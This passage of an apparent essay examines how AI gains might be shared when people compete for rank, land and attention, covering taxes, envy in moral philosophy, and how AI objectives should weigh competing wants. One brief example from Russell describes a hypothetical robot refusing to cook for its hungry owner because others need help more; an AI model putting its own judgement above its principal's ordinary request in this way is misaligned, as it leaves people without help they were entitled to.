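A guaranteed allowance of AI could do the most good where people use AI to compete, for example by giving the poorer side in a lawsuit a capable AI lawyer. But the richer side could still buy more, so to make the contest equal, a court would have to limit what AI each side could use.

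If people can sell the allowance, it works like a basic income whose value depends on the price of computing. *Abundance Is an Expenditure Condition* shows that this price could rise or fall. If better technology keeps getting more out of the same chips, and people want only so much of what the chips produce, owning chips eventually earns almost nothing. If the chips remain a hard limit on how much people can have, their owners go on earning. The allowance might therefore bring in little income just when AI is most plentiful, although people could still use the computing themselves.

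Governments could also create scarcity and share the proceeds. Growiec and colleagues describe *AI 2040: Plan A*, in which countries cap the production of robots and computing power, auction permits to build them, and pay the revenue to everyone as a "Citizen's Dividend". The dividend is large only if the cap makes permits expensive, but expensive permits also raise the price of whatever the robots produce. Windfall Trust's *Brief #14* reports that Seb Krier of Google DeepMind doubts that data-centre permits alone could pay for a larger welfare state.

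### Taxing land and taxing spending

A land value tax takes part of what a plot would rent for without any buildings on it. Owners can't respond to the tax by moving land abroad or producing less of it. If AI makes land more expensive, the tax collects some of the gains that would otherwise go to landowners.

Suppose the government takes all the land rent in the example and divides it equally among the households, in addition to splitting the 90 in gains from AI equally. The households then have more money to bid for land, so total rent settles at 90. Each household gets 30 of that rent back, and the poorest household's share of the land rises from 13.9 to 17.8 per cent. Even if the richest household kept all the gains from AI, equal payments from the rent would give the poorest 11.1 per cent of the land, more than it had before AI.

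The landowner loses everything, and may have bought the land with a lifetime's savings. A milder version would tax only the increase in rent since AI arrived. The owner would keep the original 54, the 90 would be split equally, and the poorest household would have 15 per cent of the land. Nobody would have less income than before AI.

Growiec and colleagues report two objections to a land tax from Philip Trammell and Dwarkesh Patel. Natural resources, including land, earn less than 5 per cent of all income, and assessors struggle to separate the value of a plot from the value of what stands on it. If the three households spent a twentieth of their income on land instead of a fifth, sharing the rent would raise the poorest household's share only from 13.9 to 14.9 per cent. In that case, a land tax alone would not pay for much, though it would raise more if land's share of income grew. Growiec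 and colleagues expect most income to go eventually to the owners of computers and robots, but their model does not include land.

Robert Frank has long argued for a progressive consumption tax. Households would report their income and how much they saved, and pay tax on the difference at rates that rise steeply with spending. A family that bought a grander house than its neighbours' would pay a heavy tax on the extra spending, which it could avoid by saving the money instead.

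Suppose the households have 50, 80 and 230 after an equal split, save nothing, and pay a 50 per cent tax on spending above 100. The richest household can then spend about 187 and pays 43 in tax. If the government uses the revenue for services that people would not have bought, rents fall because the richest household bids less, and the poorest household's share of the land rises from 13.9 to 15.8 per cent, although it has no more money than before. A flat consumption tax would reduce everyone's spending in the same proportion and leave their shares of land unchanged.

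The case for Frank's tax is strongest in a town where many rich households build large houses mainly to keep up with one another. If they all spend less, their houses still rank in the same order by size, so the households lose less than the government gains. Frank's tax is the only proposal here that aims to reduce the waste from competition for status as well as change who gets what.

But the tax does not apply to savings. The richest people already save the most, so their wealth, and the power it buys, could grow even further ahead of everyone else's. People who compete over wealth itself would have no reason to stop. Growiec and colleagues cite another objection, from Anton Korinek and Lee Lockwood, who favour consumption taxes while AI is taking over work. If AI systems eventually use much of the economy's output for something other than human consumption, a tax on what people consume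 would not cover that output.

### The race to save before AI arrives

People may start competing for the gains from AI long before those gains exist. Maresca (2025), in *Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations*, models households that expect AI to take over all human work at some unknown date. From that date, the wages go to whoever controls the AI, and richer households control more of it. In the basic version, a household that is 10 per cent richer on that date gets 10 per cent more AI labour.

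Each household therefore has a reason to save more than the others. Because they all do so, they consume less in the meantime and no one gets ahead, just as no one in Hirsch's crowd sees better when everyone stands on tiptoe. One-year interest rates rise to between 10 and 16 per cent, compared with about 3 per cent without this competition, because people will lend only at a rate that makes up for what wealth could win them later.

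Maresca assumes that the total amount of AI labour is fixed, which makes competition more intense than it would be if savings could pay for more AI. He also assumes that ordinary households believe the forecasts of people who follow AI closely. His interest rate figures are best read as results of these assumptions.

In the model, the race to save disappears if every household gets the same amount of AI labour, whatever its wealth. Promising equal shares early could therefore help people years before the first payment, provided they believe the promise. Frank's tax might make the race worse, because it would reward saving when people were already saving too much.

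### Sharing across countries

Most of these proposals would pay the citizens of one country. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh (2026) argue in *The Case for Globally Beneficial Technology* that everyone in the world has a claim to benefit materially from advanced technology, even if they did nothing to develop it. They concede that their argument from human rights and basic needs loses its force once people's needs are met, so they add others, including ones based on the luck of where someone is born and on the contributions that many generations everywhere made to human knowledge.

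Paying for benefit-sharing is difficult for a country that only imports AI, because it has few profits to tax. Nayebi notes that firms can often book what they earn there in another country.

Sharing across borders also affects land differently. Suppose the three households stand for three countries, each with its own land. An equal split lets people in the poorest country buy two and a half times as many goods, but they bid against one another for the same land, so none of them gets more of it. If foreigners can buy the coast, the countries are in a single market again. An equal split then helps the poorest country keep its land, whereas leaving the AI gains in the richest country helps outsiders buy it.

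Sharing might also change whom people compare themselves with. A woman in a poor village may never have thought of Californians as people like her, but she might start to if everyone on Earth received the same monthly payment from the same AI companies.

Suppose she belongs to the poorest household, has a θ of 0.5 and used to compare herself with neighbours who also had 20. She and her neighbours now have 50, two and a half times as much. If she still compares herself only with them, she gains as much as she would from a rise of about 58 per cent that only she received. If she gives equal weight to them and to the richest household, which has 230, she gains only a little. If she compares herself only with the richest household, she is worse off than before.

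No study here has tested whether this happens. The Kenyan trials measured how people felt about their neighbours' money, not about the wealth of the foreigners who sent it. Frank's view that comparisons are mostly local suggests that a payment from abroad would change little. East Germans may have compared themselves with West Germans after reunification, but they had just become citizens of the same country. People in poor countries can already see on their phones how the rich live, whether or not anybody sends them money. A family that is short of food probably worries more about food than about what Californians earn.

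## Whether a wish to be ahead of others should count as a benefit

So far, anything that made people feel worse off has counted as a loss. If dropping to eighth place bothered the richest household in the lakeside town enough, that was a reason to deny that everyone had gained. But some people may mind losing rank only because they want others to have less, and many philosophers think that wish should not count.

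Suppose AI doubles what the poorest household in the town consumes and changes nothing else. If all ten households have a θ of 0.5, comparison cancels half the gain in the town's total well-being. If θ is 1, it cancels all of it, so helping the poorest household does no good overall. Leaving comparison out of the total gives a clear gain in both cases. That seems the better answer here, but leaving comparison out would also make it much easier for an AI company to say that everyone had benefited.

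### Three arguments for leaving such wishes out

Utilitarians judge a policy by adding up its effects on everyone's well-being. The economist John Harsanyi took well-being to mean getting what one would want after learning the facts and thinking carefully. A man who envies his colleague's job might stop if he knew what the job was like. Other envious wishes would remain however much the person learned, and in 1977 Harsanyi argued that utilitarians should ignore those too, along with wishes that come from sadism, resentment and malice.

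Chang (2000), in *A Liberal Theory of Social Welfare*, sets out the reasoning. Harsanyi's first premise is that people's moral commitments to one another rest on general goodwill and sympathy. His second is that goodwill towards one person cannot oblige anyone to help that person hurt somebody else out of spite. Nobody therefore has a duty to satisfy a spiteful wish, however strong it is. A spiteful person's wishes for food and company still count as much as anyone's. (The computer scientist Stuart Russell has drawn on this argument in his proposals for designing AI.)

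Some utilitarians see no need to exclude sadistic pleasures. J. J. C. Smart thought that no pleasure is bad in itself, and that people dislike sadism only because sadists do harm. R. M. Hare added that there is no need to leave out a sadist's pleasure, because in real life it is very unlikely to outweigh the victim's suffering. Chang answers that if enough people share a cruel pleasure, their combined pleasure will outweigh any one victim's suffering.

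The pleasure that a few owners take in excluding someone may outweigh that person's loss. In the earlier example based on Imas and Madarász's model, a print was worth an extra $3 to its owner because someone who would pay $10 could not have one. With four such owners, the pleasure of exclusion is worth $12 in total, which is more than the $10 the fifth person would pay. A utilitarian who counted that pleasure would have to refuse the fifth person a print, even if a machine could make one for free.

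In a 1976 essay for The New York Review of Books, the legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin drew a different distinction, between people's *personal preferences*, for goods and opportunities of their own, and their *external preferences*, about what other people should get. He wanted to explain why the University of Texas could not justify rejecting a Black law student in 1945 by pointing out that most Texans preferred segregation.

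In one of Dworkin's examples, a town can afford either a swimming pool or a theatre. Suppose 40 residents want to swim, 50 want to see plays, and 20 would use neither but admire athletes. If the town counts only personal preferences, it builds the theatre. If it also counts the admirers' preferences, the pool wins by 60 to 50. The theatregoers lose because some of their neighbours think more highly of swimmers, even though fewer people want to swim than to see plays.

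Dworkin's premise is that utilitarianism appeals to people because it treats them as equals, so that nobody's chance of getting what they want depends on how much others respect or like them. He called counting the admirers' votes double counting, since each swimmer benefits from someone else's preference as well as their own. H. L. A. Hart, another legal philosopher, objected that ignoring the admirers is undercounting. Chang agrees that the phrase "double counting" doesn't settle the question, because it seems to fit only if someone has already decided that the admirers should not count.

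Dworkin's better argument is about people who think others deserve less. We add up everyone's preferences because we consider people equals. These people reject that equality, so it would be odd to give their view weight in the total.

Dworkin's rule also excludes kind wishes, such as a wish that athletes should do well. Harsanyi at first excluded only unkind wishes but later accepted Dworkin's wider exclusion. Chang thinks Dworkin's rule goes too far because it would exclude the satisfaction someone gets from recycling out of concern for other people. Chang would count moral beliefs that shape a person's own life, but not beliefs about how others should live.

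The rule is hardest to apply to rank. Chang notes that Dworkin never says what counts as a good of one's own, so people can describe any external preference as a personal one. A man who wants his neighbours to have smaller houses can say that he only wants the largest house in the street for himself.

Philosophers often propose rights to protect people from others' cruel wishes. If most of a town despises one family and wants to ban it from the public beach, a right of access stops the ban. Goodin (1995), in *Laundering preferences*, thinks this protection comes too late, because a council that weighs the town's contempt has already insulted the family. He would rather "launder" people's preferences by removing the objectionable ones before adding up the rest.

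Goodin bases his reasons for ignoring envy and spite on what people themselves want. A woman may envy her sister but wish she did not, so ignoring the envy respects her own judgement. People may also agree to give up their wishes about one another's lives if everyone else does the same. The ten households could agree in this way not to object to one another's gains. But the richest household might refuse, and a man who is content with his spite has no wish of his own that would justify ignoring it. For people like him, Goodin falls back on Harsanyi's argument about goodwill.

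Goodin also thinks that people launder their own preferences when they have to argue in public. He cites observers of village meetings in Thailand, who found that after a discussion people often didn't vote the way they had said they would. But arguing in public may not always launder preferences. A lakeside owner who enjoys having a view that others lack can tell a planning meeting that he is worried about traffic, and vote against new flats as he always meant to.

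### What low standing costs

All three arguments concern what people want for others. But people also have selfish reasons to care about their rank, since it can determine who gets a job or a plot of land.

Tyssedal (2024), in *Concern with Relative Position and Productive Social Cooperation*, argues that caring about rank can also protect people from bad bargains. Suppose two hunters can each catch a hare worth 4 alone, or a stag worth 20 together. The stronger hunter demands 14. A partner who cared only about the size of his own share would accept the remaining 6, since it beats a hare. A partner who hates coming second refuses, and the stronger hunter has to offer him 10. An observer might call this refusal envious, but it gains the weaker hunter 4. It works only as long as the stronger hunter needs him, and people whose jobs a machine can do may not be able to count on being needed.

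Other people's opinions of us also matter in themselves. Adam Smith thought that the rich attract attention and admiration whether or not they behave well, while the poor hide their poverty because nobody sympathises with it. Lange and Protasi cite evidence in *An interdisciplinary perspective on the value of envy* that status strongly predicts well-being, and add that esteem seems good for its own sake. If they are right, a person who loses others' esteem can be worse off, even if they wish nobody harm.

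In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), the philosopher John Rawls counts self-respect as perhaps the most important of the primary goods, the things people need whatever else they want. He first asks which principles of justice people would choose if they felt no envy. He then checks whether a society that followed those principles would make people envious enough to undermine it.

As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Envy* explains, Rawls thinks the gap between rich and poor can grow so wide that the poor cannot help losing self-esteem. He regards their envy as excusable and says that "the satisfaction of their rancor would make them better off". He expects such envy to be rare in a just society, because equal rights support people's self-respect and a competitive economy tends to keep the gaps from becoming excessive. AI could weaken that tendency if a few firms came to own most of the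 machines.

According to the encyclopedia, wide gaps probably don't cause the most envy, since people mostly envy those close to them. Frank also holds that comparisons are local. But a tenant can lose self-respect because a billionaire's lawyers treat him with contempt, even if he has never envied the billionaire.

### Envy or a complaint about fairness

In 1974 Margaret Thatcher, later the British prime minister, dismissed demands for economic equality as "the politics of envy". Someone could dismiss a demand for a share of AI profits in the same way. In *The Politics of Envy*, Archer, Thomas and Engelen reply that supporters of very unequal societies are in no position to complain about envy, because those societies depend on it. Television and magazines encourage people to want what the rich have, and this keeps people working and spending.

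Another reply is that many of these people feel resentment instead of envy. In the usual philosophical sense, people who resent something think that someone has done wrong, but they can envy someone just for being better off. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests telling the two apart by which inequalities people object to, since envious people object only to those that put them behind. If a rich engineer at an AI company campaigns for higher taxes on AI shares, including her own, envy is an unlikely explanation.

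People may also object to the power that money brings. A landlord who can evict a tenant at will dominates him, even if the landlord is kind and never does it, because the tenant has to avoid displeasing him. A tenant who wants the landlord to have less power over him does not want the landlord to be unhappy, and with a secure lease he might not care how rich the landlord was.

### Whether envy can be a fitting response

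Philosophers call an emotion fitting if it represents the situation correctly, as fear does when its object is dangerous. On one common account, an envious person would rather neither of them had some good than only the rival had it. Critics consider this a mistake, because the rival's loss gives the envious person nothing.

A warm coat keeps its wearer warm whatever other people have, but a person's rank depends on how others do. The second-best chess player in a club becomes the best when the champion retires, even without playing any better. The philosophers Justin D'Arms and Daniel Jacobson argue that envy can be fitting, because excelling at something is part of a good life and is partly a matter of being better than others.

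Archer and colleagues recount Christopher Morgan-Knapp's argument that envy of wealth, at least, is never fitting. He thinks an envious person sees someone else's advantage both as undeserved and as a sign that they themselves have lower worth, and that with wealth at least one of these beliefs is always false. If a man became a billionaire by luck, his money is no sign that anyone else has lower worth. If his money shows that he did better than others, he deserves it to that extent.

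Miriam Bankovsky objects that in some societies people judge themselves and one another by wealth, so someone else's undeserved fortune can damage a poorer person's self-esteem even though they know it was luck. She seems right about the damage, but Morgan-Knapp can still say that the poorer person is not in fact worth less. The remedy may be for people to stop treating wealth as a measure of worth, which would help without making the richer person poorer.

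Even if envy is fitting, satisfying it may not be a benefit that others should help provide. A violinist may be right that a rival's talent puts her in second place, but that is no reason for anyone to injure the rival. Lange and Protasi distinguish *benign envy*, which makes people want to rise to the other's level, from *malicious envy*, which makes them want to bring the other down. If the violinist's envy is benign, she could respond by practising more.

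They report that people are more likely to feel benign envy if they think they could get the same thing themselves, and malicious envy if they think the other person does not deserve it. If someone made a fortune from AI through luck, and nobody else had a chance of doing the same, others might therefore feel malicious envy.

### Four people

Four examples can help test the arguments on both sides. In each, a person wants to change how they compare with somebody else. A runner wants to win a race. A man wants his neighbour's house to burn down. A woman resents a man who inherited a fortune in AI shares. A tenant cannot get the council to listen to his objections to a data centre, because richer residents hire consultants who take up most of the meeting.

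The runner's wish to win should count. She does not want her rivals to suffer, and would probably get little satisfaction from winning because they were all ill. Her rivals' wishes to win count equally, and only one runner can get what she wants. This is hardly an objection to the race, since they all chose to enter it.

The man's wish for his neighbour's house to burn down should not count, however strong it is and however many people share it. If the house did burn down, nobody judging whether the fire was a good thing would think his pleasure made up for any of the loss.

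The woman's case is less obvious. Whether it is fair that the heir got so much does not depend on how many people resent it. Chang complains that a utilitarian who counted people's moral opinions as preferences would become a "political pollster", asking what people believe instead of what is true. Dworkin avoids this by allowing "ideal" arguments, which appeal to what would make a society more just, whatever people want. The woman's displeasure should therefore carry no weight of its own, but others should consider whether her complaint is correct. Harsanyi was right to leave out resentment only if people can still raise the complaint behind it.

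The tenant loses something real, whether or not he envies anyone. He would be satisfied if the council gave everyone the same ten minutes and listened as carefully to him as to the consultants, even if the richer residents kept all their money.

No single rule for comparative wishes handles all four cases correctly. Counting every such wish fully gives weight to the man's hatred and the woman's displeasure. Ignoring them all overlooks the runner's victory and the tenant's exclusion. Giving each half weight also fails, because a large enough crowd's wishes could still outweigh the neighbour's wishes about his house, and the tenant would get only half the consideration he deserves.

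### Three different wishes

The cases suggest separating three wishes: wanting others to have less, wanting a place that only some people can have, and wanting not to be treated as an inferior.

People who want others to have less do not lose a benefit when others gain. The same is probably true of the four owners who enjoy excluding others, even if they bear nobody ill will. The fifth person could have a print without taking one of theirs, so the owners would lose only the knowledge that someone has gone without. Anyone who promises that AI will benefit everyone can ignore this loss.

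Something that only some people can have, such as first prize or a lakeside house, is a real benefit to those who get it, and missing out is a real disappointment. It makes no sense to promise it to everyone, but everyone can have a fair chance to compete for it, or a turn if it can be shared, like a beach.

Everyone can escape being treated as an inferior at the same time, as Cass argued about equal citizenship. Dworkin distinguishes equal treatment, which means getting the same share, from "treatment as an equal", which means getting the same concern and respect. If one child is dying of a disease that only makes another uncomfortable, a parent does not show equal concern by tossing a coin for the last dose of medicine. Treating people as equals therefore does not require equal incomes, but it may require limits on what money can buy, such as time at a council meeting. Richer residents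 would then lose an advantage but still get as good a hearing as anyone else.

Many people have more than one of these wishes and may not know which is strongest. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes decent people who would never harm a rival but still feel better when the rival fails. An employee who becomes less satisfied after seeing a colleague's salary may want the colleague to earn less, want to be the best paid in the department, or think that the employer undervalues her work. All three reactions can produce the same θ, so surveys are not much help in telling them apart. Asking what would satisfy her may help. If a fair pay rise would be enough, she probably does not begrudge the colleague anything.

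The richest household in the lakeside town now has two and a half times its old wealth but has dropped to eighth place. Whether the drop should count against the gain depends on why the household minds it. If it only dislikes seeing others do well, the drop should not count. If it enjoyed being first, it has lost something real, which another household now has. But if the neighbours stop listening to it because it is only eighth, they harm it in a way that no household need suffer, whatever its rank.

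## How to write AI objectives when people's wants compete

An AI system's objective is whatever its makers build or train it to bring about. If a system serves one person, its objective only has to describe what that person wants. If it serves the whole lakeside town, its makers must also decide how much each household's wants count, and what to do about a household that wants its neighbours to have less.

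In *Human Compatible*, Russell (2019) works through this problem with an imaginary robot that tries to satisfy people's preferences. The robot is unsure at first what those preferences are, and learns about them by watching what people do.

### Alice, Bob and a robot

The robot works for two people, Alice and Bob. Their own levels of well-being, w_A and w_B, cover things like food, warmth and safety. Alice may also care about Bob, and her caring factor, C, is what a unit of his well-being is worth to her compared with a unit of her own. Her envy, E, makes her unhappy in proportion to how much better off Bob is. Her pride, P, makes her happy in proportion to how much better off she is than Bob. Her overall utility is

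U = w_A + C w_B − E(w_B − w_A) + P(w_A − w_B)

which is the same as

U = (1 + E + P) w_A + (C − E − P) w_B

If E and P together exceed C, Alice gains whenever Bob loses, even if her own life stays the same. Russell calls this *negative altruism*. In the formula, envy and pride have the same effect as sadism, even if Alice wishes Bob no harm. Russell thinks negative altruism is common, and retells a story from the economist Jeffrey Sachs, who met a farmer in Bangladesh after a flood. The farmer had lost his house, his animals and one of his children, but said he was pretty happy because his neighbour had lost his wife and all his children.

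The robot maximises the sum of Alice's and Bob's utilities, so each person's feelings about the other affect how much weight it gives each of them.

| | Weight on Alice's own well-being | Weight on Bob's own well-being |
|---|---|---|
| Neither has any feelings about the other | 1 | 1 |
| Bob cares about Alice (C = 0.5), but she doesn't care about him | 1.5 | 1 |
| Alice is envious and proud (E + P = 0.4), but Bob isn't | 1.4 | 0.6 |
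| Both are envious and proud (E + P = 0.4 each) | 1 | 1 |

When Bob cares about Alice but she doesn't care about him, he ends up with less than she does because he is kinder. Russell accepts this, since Bob would not want the robot to take anything from Alice to give to him, and suggests imagining that Alice is Bob's newborn daughter. It is harder to accept that the robot gives Alice more than twice Bob's weight because she is envious and he isn't. If both are equally envious, the effects cancel out. Adding up all preferences therefore favours people who are more envious than those around them.

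### Telling envy from weak caring

Russell considers having the robot give pride and envy little or no weight, much as Harsanyi wanted utilitarians to ignore them. He is blunter in his slides for a talk, *Provably Beneficial AI*, where he writes "Zero out negative-altruism preferences" and lists sadism, pride and envy. But in the book he points out two difficulties.

One is that the robot may not be able to tell an envious person from someone who cares only a little. Suppose Alice has a C of 0.6, an E of 0.3 and a P of 0.1. Her utility is then 1.4 w_A + 0.2 w_B, so she would give up one unit of well-being only if Bob gained more than seven. Now suppose Anna feels no envy or pride, but has a C of only 1/7. She would also give up one unit only if Bob gained more than seven. Alice and Anna make the same choice every time, however long the robot watches them. (In both cases the comparison weight,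 θ, is −1/7, because it measures only the balance between caring and comparing.)

If the robot ignores envy and pride, Alice's objective becomes w_A + 0.6 w_B, while Anna's is still w_A + w_B/7. Suppose the robot can give one unit to the woman it serves or three units to Bob. Three units for Bob are worth 1.8 under Alice's new objective and about 0.43 under Anna's, so the robot should give to Bob if it serves Alice but not if it serves Anna. If it mistakes Anna for Alice, it overestimates how much she cares about Bob and gives him three units when she would rather have had the one unit herself.

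More evidence might help the robot tell Alice and Anna apart. Russell notes that people usually envy what they can see, such as possessions, rather than well-being itself. If so, Alice's envy should disappear when she can't see Bob's gain. She would then give up one unit to relieve his secret toothache if the relief was worth more than 1.7 units to him, while Anna would still need it to be worth seven. People may also dislike being behind without enjoying being ahead, as in the online experiment by Ifcher and others. In that case, Alice would become more generous once she was ahead of Bob, but Anna would not. However, the robot would need to see many such choices, and people rarely face them one at a time.

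Russell's other difficulty is that pride and envy, especially in milder forms such as self-respect and admiration for others, may be essential to self-esteem. In the formula, E and P would have to cover both Alice's wish that Bob had less and her wish not to be treated as his inferior, so a robot that set them to zero would ignore both wishes. It might rate a job she is proud of and one where everybody looks down on her as equally good for her, provided the pay and hours were the same.

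### A hundred applicants with loyal assistants

A robot that gave everyone's wants equal weight would be hard to sell. In another of Russell's examples, Harriet comes home hungry, and her robot tells her to make her own dinner because people in Somalia need its help more. He concludes that a robot must have some loyalty to its owner, perhaps in proportion to what the owner paid.

Some researchers want assistants to be more loyal. *Whose Side Is Your Agent On?* (2026) discusses AI agents that deal with other people on a user's behalf, for example by phoning a company to negotiate a bill. It argues that developers have mostly built and tested agents for conversations with the user. A test of helpfulness may even give an agent credit for helping the company.

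But perfect loyalty would not solve the problem for 100 people who apply for 10 places. Their average chance is 10 per cent. If only one applicant has an AI assistant and it raises her chance to 30 per cent, the other 99 applicants' average falls to 9.8 per cent. If all 100 have equally good assistants, the average is 10 per cent again, because there are still only 10 places.

Employers may also learn less from the applications. In *Making Talk Cheap*, Galdin and Silbert (2025) studied coding jobs on Freelancer.com, where workers send a short written proposal and their asking price. Galdin says in Tuck School of Business' *What Happens to Hiring When AI Writes Job Applications?* that an employer there may get about 60 applications within a few minutes. Galdin and Silbert used a language model to measure how closely each proposal was tailored to the job, and click records to measure how long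 the worker had spent on it.

Before language models became common, tailoring a proposal took effort, and workers who made that effort were more likely to finish the job successfully, so employers valued it. Making a proposal one standard deviation more tailored raised a worker's chance of being hired as much as lowering the bid by $26, on jobs with bids of $30 to $250. After language models spread, employers gave much less weight to tailoring, and it no longer predicted whether the worker would finish the job.

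Galdin and Silbert then simulated the earlier market without any information from written proposals. The most able fifth of workers were hired 19 per cent less often, and the least able fifth 14 per cent more often. Employers could no longer recognise the better workers, who also tended to charge more, so cheaper workers won more jobs. Wages fell by 5 per cent, but the total benefit to workers and employers fell by only 1 per cent.

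Other experiments find smaller effects. In research by Bo Cowgill and colleagues, reported by Columbia Business School, generative AI made evaluators 4 to 9 per cent worse at telling skilled candidates from less qualified ones. *Labor market signals* (2026) found that language models improved weaker applicants' cover letters the most, but did not get those applicants more interviews, because the improvements were mainly in standard passages that recruiters care little about. Recruiters who learned that applicants were using AI put more value on good letters written by people.

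Strong candidates may also end up working harder. Suppose that looking like a strong candidate is worth 12 units of effort to anyone, and that each improvement to an application takes a strong candidate 2 units and a weak one 4. Strong candidates can stand out by making three improvements, which take them 6 units, because a weak candidate would need 12 units to match them and so would gain nothing. If free AI help cuts the effort per improvement to 1 unit for strong candidates and 1.5 for weak ones, strong candidates need eight improvements to stand out. These take them 8 units, a third more than before, even though each improvement takes half the effort.

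Vaccari (2026), in *The Market for AI-Assisted Signaling*, shows that AI help with job applications can be harmful overall, even if employers still identify every strong candidate correctly. Companies that sell the help can profit by making their tools better for weak applicants, because strong applicants then have to buy more help to stay ahead.

Employers can ask for evidence that is harder to fake, such as a supervised work trial. But supervision takes time, so employers can't offer every applicant a long trial. Vaccari also finds that a requirement to check applicants more thoroughly can leave employers knowing less, because the AI company responds by changing its prices and which applicants it serves.

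### Serving the user and serving everyone else

In *Aligned with Whom?*, Korinek and Balwit (2022) distinguish two goals for AI design. An AI system has *direct alignment* if it pursues goals consistent with those of its operator, the person or organisation running it. It has *social alignment* if its goals are consistent with those of society more broadly, including everyone it affects. In one of their examples, a developer builds a system to keep people on a social network for longer. He discovers that it also makes them more politically polarised, but carries on. The system has direct alignment because it does what he wants, but it lacks social alignment because of the polarisation it causes.

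All 100 application assistants could be directly aligned. Ninety people would miss out even without the assistants, so their loss is not the whole social problem. Korinek and Balwit describe two companies whose AI systems take customers from each other. Each system harms the other company, but society accepts this if the companies obey the law and consumers benefit, so both systems can still be socially aligned. Most people also accept that a good applicant may take a place that someone else wanted. They have less reason to accept effort that leaves everyone where they started, or application letters that make it harder to find the right person for the job.

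No single assistant can solve this, because an applicant whose assistant held back would probably lose her place. The applicants need a rule that applies to all of them, such as a limit on the length of applications. Households that buy bigger cars to keep up with one another also need a common rule.

The usual remedies for harm to outsiders are liability, which makes people pay for harm afterwards, and regulation, which restricts in advance what they can do. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) discusses both for AI agents and warns that it can be hard to trace who caused the harm. An agent can also repeat a mistake many more times than a person would before anyone notices. Regulation seems more promising here, because liability would do little for the 99 applicants whose chances each fall by 0.2 percentage points. Nobody would go to court over so small a loss.

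AI companies have their own rules about people other than the user. In *Claude's Constitution*, published in January 2026, Anthropic says it wants its model Claude to balance helping the individuals it works with against avoiding broader harms. If these conflict, Claude should generally put safety and ethics ahead of helpfulness. That should stop it from inventing a degree for a job applicant. But an honest, well-written cover letter doesn't clearly harm the other applicants, although 100 such letters together may give the employer less information for choosing among them.

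Another way to protect outsiders is to count them among the people an AI system serves. Economists use the word *principal* for a person on whose behalf someone else acts. *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem* (2026) points out that an AI system's principal could be its user, its designer, the company that runs it or anyone it affects. If everyone it affects is a principal, its makers need some way to combine everyone's wants.

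### Five ways to combine people's wants

Suppose the lakeside town asks a machine to decide which household leads the summer parade (rank), who lives in the lakeside house (land), and who speaks during the one free hour at the town meeting (attention). The table shows what the machine might do under different objectives.

| Objective | Leading the parade | The lakeside house | The hour at the meeting |
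|---|---|---|---|
| Add up all wants | Choose the household whose lead gives the highest total, after subtracting its rivals' envy | Give it to the household that would gain most, with the same subtraction | Give most time to those who most want to speak or be heard |
| Leave out envy and pride | Treat the choice as almost unimportant | Give it to the household that would most enjoy living there | Ignore any wish to speak for longer than a rival |
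| Secure a minimum first | Nothing, since only one household can lead | Make sure everyone has a decent home before considering this one | Give everyone a few minutes first |
| Let people bargain or vote | Let households trade turns, or choose the most popular | Give it to whoever offers the others most, or let the majority decide | Let people swap their minutes, or let the majority choose speakers |
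| Follow agreed norms for each role | Act like a fair judge and apply published rules | Act like a housing officer and use a waiting list or a lottery | Act like a good chair and give each speaker equal time |

### Adding up wants that people may misreport

If an AI gives a lakeside house to whichever household says it would gain most, every household has a reason to exaggerate. Fickinger, Zhuang and colleagues (2020) study this problem in *Multi-Principal Assistance Games*. In their model, a robot watches several people, works out what each wants, and maximises their total satisfaction. A person who has the robot to themselves does best by honestly showing it what they want, but someone who shares it with others may gain by misleading it.

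Fickinger and colleagues applied a theorem that the philosopher Allan Gibbard proved in 1973. Suppose people care much more about what the robot does later than about the demonstrations they give it. If the robot's response involves no chance, each person has a best way to behave whatever the others do in only two kinds of system: those where the robot can choose between only two outcomes, and those where one person decides everything. Fickinger and colleagues also simulated two people showing a robot how to move around a small grid. When their goals differed enough, one of them did better by taking a route she did not like, because it shifted the robot's estimate in her favour.

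People have less reason to mislead a machine if they must give something up to do it. Suppose Ann enjoys a weekend at the theatre by 3 units and a weekend at the lake by 2, and would gain 6 units from having the lakeside house. If the machine asks her how much she loves the lake, she loses nothing by lying. But if it watches where she spends ten weekends, she would have to give up 10 units of enjoyment to pretend she loves the lake, which is more than she would gain from the house. Fickinger and colleagues find that this kind of loss reduces the incentive to mislead. However, relying on behaviour makes the machine's information depend on what people are able to do, since a household that works every weekend cannot show that it loves the lake.

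Even when people report honestly what they want, maximising total pleasure can give strange results. Russell's slides mention Robert Nozick's "utility monster", an imaginary creature that gets so much more pleasure than anyone else from whatever it receives that a machine maximising the total would give it everything.

Leaving out envy and pride removes one reason for the machine to favour some people over others, but it gives people a reason to hide their motives. The lakeside owner who wants to keep his exclusive view could complain to the machine about traffic, as he does at planning meetings. The machine would have to judge his motives from his behaviour, which is hard, as the example of Alice and Anna shows.

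### Securing a minimum first

Some objectives put the worst off first. Korinek and Balwit describe one, named after John Rawls, under which the AI makes the worst-off person as well off as possible. Under a less demanding version, the AI brings everybody up to a decent minimum and then pursues some other goal.

The minimum can be defined by goods or by satisfaction, and the choice can change who gets help first. Suppose the poorest household rates its life at 6 out of 10, while the household that used to be the richest in town rates its life at 3 because it has dropped to eighth place. An AI system that helped the least satisfied household first would help the richer one. People could also get help sooner by claiming to be miserable. A minimum of living space, medical care or speaking time is harder to abuse, because the system can check what people have instead of relying on how they say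 they feel.

Once everyone has the minimum, the machine still needs another rule for the parade and the lakeside house.

### Bargaining and voting

People can sometimes settle competing wants among themselves. One household might let another have the lakeside house in exchange for money or the right to lead the parade every year. *Microeconomic Foundations of Multi-Agent Learning* (2026) studies AI systems that pay others to take account of the effects of their actions. It proves that such payments can achieve the best total outcome in its models, even when the paying system does not control events itself and must learn what the others want.

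The outcome with the highest total benefit may not be fair. Richer households can offer more for the house, so the same households may keep getting it. People who have nothing the others want cannot bargain.

Voting gives everyone the same say, but the result may depend on how the machine counts the votes. *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* (Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues, 2024) gives an example with 23 voters and three options. The options could be a public beach, new flats and a nature reserve on the same piece of lakeshore.

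| Number of voters | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | Beach | Flats | Reserve |
| 4 | Beach | Reserve | Flats |
| 9 | Flats | Reserve | Beach |
| 4 | Reserve | Beach | Flats |
| 2 | Reserve | Flats | Beach |

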